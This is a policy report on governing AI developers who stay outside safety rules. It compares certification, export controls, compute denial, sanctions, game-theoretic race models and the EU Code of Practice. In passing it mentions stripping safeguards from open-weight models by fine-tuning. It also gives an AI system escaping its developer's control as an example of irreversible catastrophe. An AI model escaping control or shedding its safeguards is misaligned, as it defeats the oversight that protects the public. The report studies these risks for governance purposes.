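# Governing AI developers who do not cooperate: certification, export controls, compute monitoring and sanctions compared

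## Who are the developers who do not cooperate, and what tools exist for dealing with them?

Non-cooperating AI developers are companies, groups and state bodies that build or modify capable AI without following the safety rules in question. Some never accepted the rules, while others accepted them and secretly break them. Governments and industry bodies can respond in broadly two ways: they can offer a benefit to developers who join, such as a certificate that customers or regulators value, or they can withhold something a developer needs (chips, rented computing power, models, money, trade) without its agreement. Law that binds everyone in one country falls between the two.

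Most of the concern is about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them by the danger they could pose, as highly capable general models that could, for example, let a non-expert design a new biological weapon. It gives three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread rapidly, which lets people get round the safeguards. This rapid spread is much of the reason why developers outside the rules are a separate policy problem.

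### What a developer needs, and what others can withhold

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms (the methods for learning from the data), computing power, and skilled people to combine them. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, often thousands of them in one large data centre. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. China's draft export rules of October 2026 include a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that threshold. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

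Compute is the input that outsiders can most easily withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to ship, a few firms dominate key steps of their production, and large clusters are detectable. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can easily copy and share. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues caution that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, buyers have an incentive to divert chips, and some small specialised models could be dangerous on very little compute.

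Like chips, data-centre capacity can be withheld, though a developer refused by one owner may find another in a different country. Access to staff is harder to restrict. A state can bar foreigners from its laboratories, but this also harms its own developers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 percent.

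Starting from somebody else's model is also less expensive. A developer who obtains another's weights skips the stage that uses the most compute. One who can only send questions to a model can still use distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers so that it takes on some of the first one's abilities. A company can guard its weights and close accounts that look suspicious, but neither measure helps once the weights are public.

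### Six kinds of developer outside the rules

Whether a developer counts as non-cooperating depends on the rules in question. The same company can cooperate with one set of rules but not another, and it can fit more than one of the descriptions below.

The mildest case is a company that does not join a voluntary scheme in its own country. In 2025 a group of Chinese developers renewed and slightly widened a set of voluntary safety commitments, but DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese laboratories, was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Staying out breaks no law and does not prove that a company tests its models less carefully than the signatories do.

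Other developers obey the law of a different state. On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, told the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The next day, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 for any enterprise to download. The order to Anthropic gave the US government no control over what Z.ai published in China.

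A covert violator signs an agreement and then secretly breaks it. For example, a company might promise outside testing of every large model, then train one in a rented data centre abroad and use it internally without telling anyone. Other companies fail openly to keep their commitments. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, safety pledges from a 2024 summit, had fulfilled them, and that compliance worldwide was patchy. Outsiders could establish this by checking whether the companies had published what they promised, but finding a secret training run takes quite different methods.

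Another kind of developer releases open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A developer like this may have broken no rules and may have tested its model well. But according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), nobody can recall a model after release, and users can get around its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

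Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions goodwill abroad, attention from investors and recruits, and a shortage of chips as reasons Chinese developers release their weights. The shortage makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. If it is part of the motive, then chip controls, though intended as a safety measure, also encourage open release somewhat.

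Open release also lets people modify models that others built. Most of them do nothing wrong. In June 2026, for example, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The worry is about those who train the safeguards out. China's AI safety framework, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), warns that open models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Carnegie found the framework's proposed remedy unsatisfying. Distillation without permission and theft of weights raise a similar problem, because in each case the original developer has lost control over what happens next. The new holder may be a handful of people who have never bought chips in bulk or offered a product to the public, so a regulator has little to notice.

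Finally, a state programme can be outside every agreement. A military laboratory might train a model for its own use, on chips the state already owns, and never offer it to the public. A certifier would have no access to the model. The state can exempt the laboratory from domestic law, and a treaty would help only if the state joined and let inspectors in.

### Foreign does not mean unregulated

Several of these examples are Chinese, and China does regulate its developers. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials can demand explanations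 of the training data and the algorithms, and can suspend the service if a provider refuses to correct a violation. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

The text does not make clear how difficult the filing is. To find out, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Companies usually begin with an older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. A product aimed at the public then needs a second, much harder filing. The company submits a self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and it opens test accounts so that the authorities can try the model before launch. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

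Scholars disagreed about whether this procedure amounts to registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many firms only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan observed that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan's account, since they indicate that officials can keep a model offline. However, the sources contradicted one another on details, and the procedure was still changing.

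By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with a further 955 applications that use an already filed model and need only a local registration, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system. Graylin and Rosenwasser write of more than 700 "large models" at the end of 2025, which is a little loose because the filings give neither the number of models nor the number of companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so the totals cannot show how strict it is.

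Graylin and Rosenwasser think the filings show that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. That seems right, but the review may not cover the dangers that worry other governments. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security comes first, and the rules require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". A chatbot could pass on those grounds without anyone checking whether it helps with a cyberattack. Bit Wise also thought some companies might launch abroad first while they waited for a decision at home, which would give foreign users the model before the regulator had finished reviewing it.

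The Chinese system may be expanding. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a new standards working group whose chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", but setting up a standards group falls well short of making a test mandatory.

### Consent, domestic law and denial

Voluntary standards and certification need the developer's consent. Under certification, someone checks a developer or a state against a standard and issues a certificate that carries some benefit. Companies may sign or decline the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a prominent voluntary instrument. Anderljung and colleagues thought that voluntary certification could achieve some compliance but would probably not be enough unless governments could also punish violations or require licences.

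Binding domestic law applies to every developer in a jurisdiction, whether or not they agree to it. Besides the Chinese measures, Graylin and Rosenwasser list California's frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, and the EU's enforcement powers, dating from August 2026, over the general-purpose models with the most serious risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American states have kept passing AI laws while the federal government works to remove regulation it considers burdensome.

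A law has little power over developers outside its jurisdiction. It can set conditions for foreign developers who want to do business in the country, but beyond that it can mostly just shut them out. For example, Article 20 of the Chinese central government's measures lets the internet regulator have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service from abroad that does not meet the rules. Blocking a service protects users inside the country but does not stop the foreign company from training whatever it likes.

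Denial measures do not depend on a developer's consent or its wish to enter a market. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful training chips and of chipmaking equipment. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts this as one of two shocks to Chinese developers that year, the other being the arrival of OpenAI's language technology. Limits on renting chips over a network, financial sanctions and the Entity List work on the same principle. The Entity List is the BIS list of named organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. An article in Lawfare discusses proposals to use sanctions and the Entity List against Chinese distillation, and objects that scarcity makes firms more dependent on Beijing and so strengthens the incentives for distillation.

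Denial requires cooperation from chip makers, cloud companies and banks instead of the developer. They have to refuse access, and they may lack the means to do so precisely. In June 2026, BIS issued the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government has since reversed the decision on Fable 5.

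China, whose companies are the usual target of denial measures, may join the United States in using them and apply them to frontier models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The restrictions would cover the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 exceeds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Press accounts differ on whether a model of that size must also have been trained on data that Beijing classes as important. The commerce ministry cited misuse by non-state actors and malicious entities, among other reasons, and promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, so the draft may slow open releases without ending them. Comments were due by 15 November. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten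 Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope as still unsettled on 20 November, although exporters already have to register the listed technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such an interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

### Residual risk

Each of these tools leaves some residual risk, which is the risk of serious harm that remains when the tool works as designed, plus the risk that evasion adds. Even if every large developer in one country joins a certification scheme and complies with it, a foreign company can still release a dangerous open-weight model without breaking the scheme's rules. A member that secretly trains a model adds to that risk. Chip controls that work perfectly still leave the target with the chips it already owns and those it can make domestically, and they don't stop it from building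 harmful models that need few chips. Smuggling adds to the risk by giving the target more chips.

Evasion and gaps in a rule's design call for different remedies. Better inspection reduces evasion but doesn't close gaps. A wider rule may close a gap, but it may also give more people a reason to evade. The comparison of regimes below therefore covers both problems for each of the six kinds of developer. The results are mostly rankings, because the evidence rarely supports numerical estimates.

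## When does one developer outside the rules undo the caution of those inside?

The risk that remains when one developer does not cooperate depends on how developers' precautions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which individual contributions can produce a public good, meaning something that a whole group shares, such as flood protection. Under the sum rule, the contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. A sea wall follows the weakest-link rule when each neighbour maintains one stretch of it, because the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

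Protection against everyday misuse of AI, such as fraud and fake images, depends roughly on the sum of all developers' precautions. If four companies of similar size block most requests for scam emails and a fifth blocks none, there will still be far fewer scam emails than before, unless the scammers all move to the fifth company. Preventing an irreversible catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one engineered pathogen, or one AI system that escapes its developer's control, could be enough, and everyone else's care would not repair the damage. A determined attacker can also turn ordinary misuse into a weakest-link problem by trying every model and using the least guarded one. Some kinds of defence are best-shot problems, in which one company's success can protect everyone. For example, when one company finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes the fix, everybody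 can install it.

The incentive to free ride, leaving the work to others, also differs between the rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be least under weakest link and greatest under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who holds back from a weakest-link good lowers the total for everyone, including themselves. But an AI developer who skimps on safety may also win customers that way, a gain that Hirshleifer's rules don't include.

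### Five developers, one of them outside

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single outsider matters. Five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. A certification regime then persuades four of them to take precautions that cut their individual risk to 0.2 percent. The combined risk falls to 1 − (0.998⁴ × 0.98), or 2.8 percent. Without the fifth developer, it would be about 0.8 percent.

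Certification still removed about 70 percent of the risk, so the outsider did not undo the caution of the other four. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the total risk would depend only on the least careful developer, and certifying the others would not have reduced it. One failure is enough to ruin everyone, but when each developer's probability of failure is small, the total risk is very nearly the sum of those probabilities, so each developer's caution lowers it.

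But the outsider does limit how far the members can reduce the total risk. If all four members became perfectly safe, a 2 percent risk would remain. Halving the outsider's risk would do slightly more good, bringing the total down to 1.8 percent. The outsider's effect also grows over time. Over ten years with no further change, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 25 percent, compared with 8 percent if the fifth developer had stayed idle.

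Now suppose the outsider takes customers from the others because it doesn't pay for testing. If each developer's risk is proportional to its market share and the outsider's share rises from a fifth to two fifths, its risk doubles to 4 percent while each member's falls to 0.15 percent, for a total of 4.6 percent. On these assumptions, the outsider would need about 96 percent of the market to bring the total risk back to 9.6 percent.

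The members' reaction is a bigger worry. If they relax their precautions to keep their customers, and each member's risk rises from 0.2 to 1 percent, the total risk becomes 5.9 percent even if the outsider gains no customers and changes nothing. If they give up their precautions altogether, the total returns to 9.6 percent.

### An outsider who is a year behind

An outsider may also have weaker technology than the members. Assuming, for illustration, that a careless developer is a year behind and that this lowers its chance of causing a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, the total risk would fall to 1.8 percent. The members would also have a year to find new dangers and warn others.

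The 1 percent figure could be too high or too low. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, implies that a follower who is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. That would make the lag more valuable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that being behind leads developers to take more risks, which would make the lag less valuable. However, its central findings came from exploratory analysis, and the races were short and stylised.

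A lag helps much less if a model that matches last year's frontier is enough to cause the harm. Everyone who reaches that level then adds to the risk, including people who never tried to compete with the leaders. Suppose twenty smaller groups get there next year, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Together with the original five developers, four of them still certified, they bring the total chance of a disaster to 12.1 percent, which is higher than before anyone was certified.

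*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the number of such groups tends to grow. As chips improve, the same money buys more computing operations, and as training methods improve, the same operations yield more performance. Any fixed level of performance therefore becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. The leaders also move ahead, because the same budget now buys them more performance, which the paper calls the performance effect.

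The access effect can be very large. Training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the compute needed for this kind of image recognition every nine months. Together, those two rates would cut the cost of a given result by about 72 percent a year. These rates may not hold for today's frontier models, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact rate.

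If the developers that spend the most usually discover dangerous new abilities first, as Pilz and colleagues expect, regulating those developers gives governments some warning before the abilities spread. The leaders can also use their better models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks in fields where extra performance stops being useful, because followers keep improving while leaders have little left to gain.

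Two complications make the warning shorter than the basic version of the model implies. That version assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, so it leaves out published and stolen weights. It also barely covers small specialised AI systems, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, which was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3.

### How competition wears down precautions

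In the five-developer example, the members' reaction is a guess. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) tries to derive it from what each developer wants. In the paper's model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

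A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so the equilibrium is s = μ/(en), or complete safety where the formula gives more than 1.

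With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams take every precaution, so the risk of disaster is zero. Five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, which makes the risk 60 percent. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk to 20 percent.

More information can increase the risk. If the two teams each know their own capability but not the other's, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If each also knows the rival's capability, the risk reaches 42 percent, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. However, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own.

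None of these teams is malicious, and all of them would be better off if everyone took full precautions. But the model makes strong assumptions, including that the team with the best score always wins, that taking precautions always slows a team down, and that the race happens only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally, because it leaves every team with nothing. A developer who expected others to suffer most of the damage would presumably take even less care.

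In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced certain victory with a probability of winning. Two states compete, and state i wins with probability exp(mkᵢ) / [exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)], where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as m grows the state with the higher k becomes almost sure to win. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly raises a state's chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when the race is highly decisive, but it is safer in less decisive races, partly because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

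They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which brings the model closer to the five-developer example. When the loser's carelessness can also harm everyone, each side's own precautions protect it less, so it invests less in them. In the version where capabilities are unknown, if enmity is at its maximum and both sides contribute equally to overall safety, each side's safety falls to as little as half its previous level.

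An imaginary rival can have the same effect as a real one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The example illustrates the model without testing it, but a suspected covert AI programme could make careful developers hurry in the same way.

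*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed calculation for present-day companies. It models three laboratories that divide their compute between research, safety and customers as AI advances from automating the engineering of new models to outperforming top human experts. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger and improves its chance of a commercial prize by arriving early. If they race, the advance takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule on research that maximises their joint pay-off, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

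One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In the baseline case, the other two labs don't respond to a small slowdown by one lab and only partly match a large one. Extra safety work helps, but the labs partly offset it by racing harder. If all three must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk falls only to about 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on how fast they develop.

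These figures are hypothetical. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The calculation shows what would follow if competition were that strong, but does not establish that it is.

### Is it competition or coordination?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that whether a company would stop if its rival did depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from advancing. When the risk is low relative to the profit, each of two firms continues whatever the other does, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too.

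They also consider a rival that never stops, which is about as close as these models come to a developer outside the rules. In their simplest setting, firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes, even if no such rival exists and both were willing to stop.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that professional norms and shared standards can be enough when the problem is coordination, but that governance may need explicit rewards and sanctions when each developer gains by cutting corners whatever the others do. They think the second situation is more likely for advanced AI because of its military and economic value.

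Company leaders' public statements sound more like the first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company's models require. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

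Other laboratories had similar clauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 warned that whether the company adopted its protocols might depend on whether developers across the field adopted similar ones.

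The OpenAI clause applied only if a rival had released something dangerous. Anthropic's condition concerns the size of its lead, so a competitor could weaken Anthropic's commitment just by catching up, even if it tested its own models carefully. A measure that held competitors back might make it easier for Anthropic to pause, though a lead would not guarantee a pause.

### Do the laboratories overstate the pressure?

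Such clauses show what companies want to be free to do, which is weaker evidence than a case where a rival forced them to lower their standards. Companies also have an interest in claiming that they have no choice. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and other American AI leaders soon voiced support. Some critics suspect a commercial motive behind the calls for a slowdown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

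The same paper gives a theoretical reason to doubt that racing is inevitable. In its model, two firms can speed up, pause and resume, and both risk losing all future profits once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The paper compares two equilibria, racing and restraint. Only racing is possible when the hazard is low, both are possible at intermediate levels, and only restraint is possible when the hazard is high. A company that believes its technology could destroy the industry should therefore have a selfish reason to slow down. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

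*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much bleaker, concluding that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, the players race however big the shared catastrophe might be. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a player would lose by coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the case for racing even on assumptions that supporters of racing accept, though it is mainly about governments, not companies.

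There is little direct evidence from the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. It also finds limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. The race experiment cannot answer the question either, because every version included a rival and the players risked only their own loss.

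Customers may instead push developers to be more careful. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. A bank choosing a model for its customer service might well pay more for safety in this way. But businesses may not bear the costs of a catastrophe that mostly harms other people. The main analysis also excludes competing providers and open-weight models, leaving them to possible extensions, so it does not cover what happens when a customer can switch to a less careful developer.

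## What do certification and voluntary standards do about a developer who stays out?

Customers can reward careful developers only if they know which ones are careful, and certification is meant to provide that information. But developers have to apply for a certificate, so under a purely voluntary regime, a developer who stays out loses only the benefits of having one.

### From standard to certificate

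A certification regime starts with a standard, a written list of what a developer must do, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release or protecting model weights from theft. An auditor checks the developer against the list, and if the developer passes, it receives a certificate and whatever benefit comes with it. The certifier can withdraw both if the developer later falls short.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, sketches how the industry could run such a scheme for AI security. A company would register its model and assess itself. An outside auditor would then examine the company, a committee would review the result, and the certificate would appear in a public register. The company would then have to report incidents and regularly scan its systems for weaknesses. If it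 fell short, the scheme's managers could demand a plan to fix the problem, suspend or cancel the certificate, and publish the failure.

It also matters whether the auditor certifies a model or a company. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers change their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one model is soon out of date. He prefers to certify the company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

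The heaviest penalty in a voluntary scheme is usually loss of the certificate. That penalty works only on a company that values its certificate, so it has no effect on a developer that never applied for one.

### Which benefits could draw a developer in?

The most general benefit of certification is extra customers. Ball expects AI companies to depend on their reputations when they sell to businesses in regulated industries, and he thinks a certificate with some government backing could matter more to them than an ordinary fine. This could persuade a domestic company that has so far declined to join, or a foreign or open-weight developer that wants those customers, though it would probably have less effect on a developer whose model people choose mainly because it is free to download.

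Governments can reserve public contracts for certified developers, which gives companies that want to sell to that government a reason to get certified. Insurers could also charge certified developers less. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for American makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment. AI companies with the same problem would have a good reason to seek certification if insurers accepted it as evidence of lower risk.

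Protection from liability is valuable to companies that expect lawsuits. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up marketed mainly to Westerners and that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business using Manus had harmed somebody, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame. Protection from American lawsuits would therefore attract Anthropic more than it would attract the start-up.

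Open-weight developers are a harder case. Ball argues that courts would in practice hold them liable however careful they were, because a developer who keeps the weights private can always take further precautions. Legal protection would therefore help them a lot, or at least those within reach of American courts. But they usually cannot monitor how people use their models, and they cannot stop users from removing safeguards, so they would struggle to pass an audit that required either. Ball suggests they could have their own certifiers and standards.

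A certificate can also make it easier for a company to prove to a regulator that it obeys the law. The EU offers this benefit, but it helps only developers who have to prove compliance.

None of this has much effect on the remaining kinds of developer. A military laboratory has no customers to reassure, and someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model is unlikely to seek an audit. A covert violator may be eager for the certificate, because it makes the rest of the company's conduct look trustworthy.

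### Why the careful tend to join first

Voluntary schemes are prone to adverse selection, in which those who join differ systematically from those whose participation matters most. AI certification is least burdensome for developers who already take precautions.

Suppose a certificate brings in $50 million a year, and meeting the standard requires spending $100 million a year on precautions. A careful developer that already spends $90 million joins, because it only has to spend another $10 million. A careless developer that spends nothing stays out, because it would have to spend $100 million to gain $50 million. The scheme therefore makes the careful developer slightly safer but doesn't change the careless one.

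A lower standard may achieve even less. If meeting it costs $70 million, the careful developer receives a certificate for what it was doing anyway, the careless one still stays out, and nobody spends more on safety. The careless developer joins only when the cost falls below $50 million. The scheme then adds precautions where there were none, which is where safety spending probably does the most good. But both developers then have the same certificate, so customers can't use it to tell them apart and may stop paying extra for it.

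Certifiers who do not check properly can attract untrustworthy applicants, because a seal that is easy to get is worth most to a company that could not earn trust in any other way. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared websites with and without a privacy seal. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites.

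Once most careful developers have joined a voluntary standard, however, customers may assume that anyone still outside has something to hide and buy from someone else. This pressure is weaker when outsiders can give an innocent reason for staying out, such as a legal objection to its text, or when their customers care mostly about price.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most developed example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It appeared on 10 July 2025 and accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with over 1,400 participants.

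The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These models match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones and have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules.

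A company joins the Code by having a senior executive sign a form. It can join or withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows the Code. During the first year, until August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

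The legal benefit of signing the Code is limited. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe the Code as a temporary tool until the EU has formal technical standards. A company that meets those standards will be legally presumed to comply, a benefit the Code does not provide. The Commission must take a signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, but signing gives no immunity.

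Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list. Some of the early signatories may have withdrawn, but the Commission lists only signatories that agree to publication, so a missing name does not prove that a company withdrew or never signed.

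Meta does not appear either, and its reason is public. The lawyer Corinne Khayat recounts that Meta announced its categorical refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published. The company objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations. Both have a point, since the Code turns broad legal duties into specific measures, and a company might have preferred to meet those duties in another way. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Meta had accepted a different voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content.

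Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. For anyone mainly worried about catastrophes, this is much better than if xAI had signed only the chapters on transparency and copyright.

### What happens to a company that does not sign

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, it should report how it complies and explain why its measures are enough, for example by comparing them one by one with the Code's. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about what they do. The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding.

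Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. It can also evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. Its powers under *Article 93* extend to restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

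Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could pay up to €3 billion. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act, or for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

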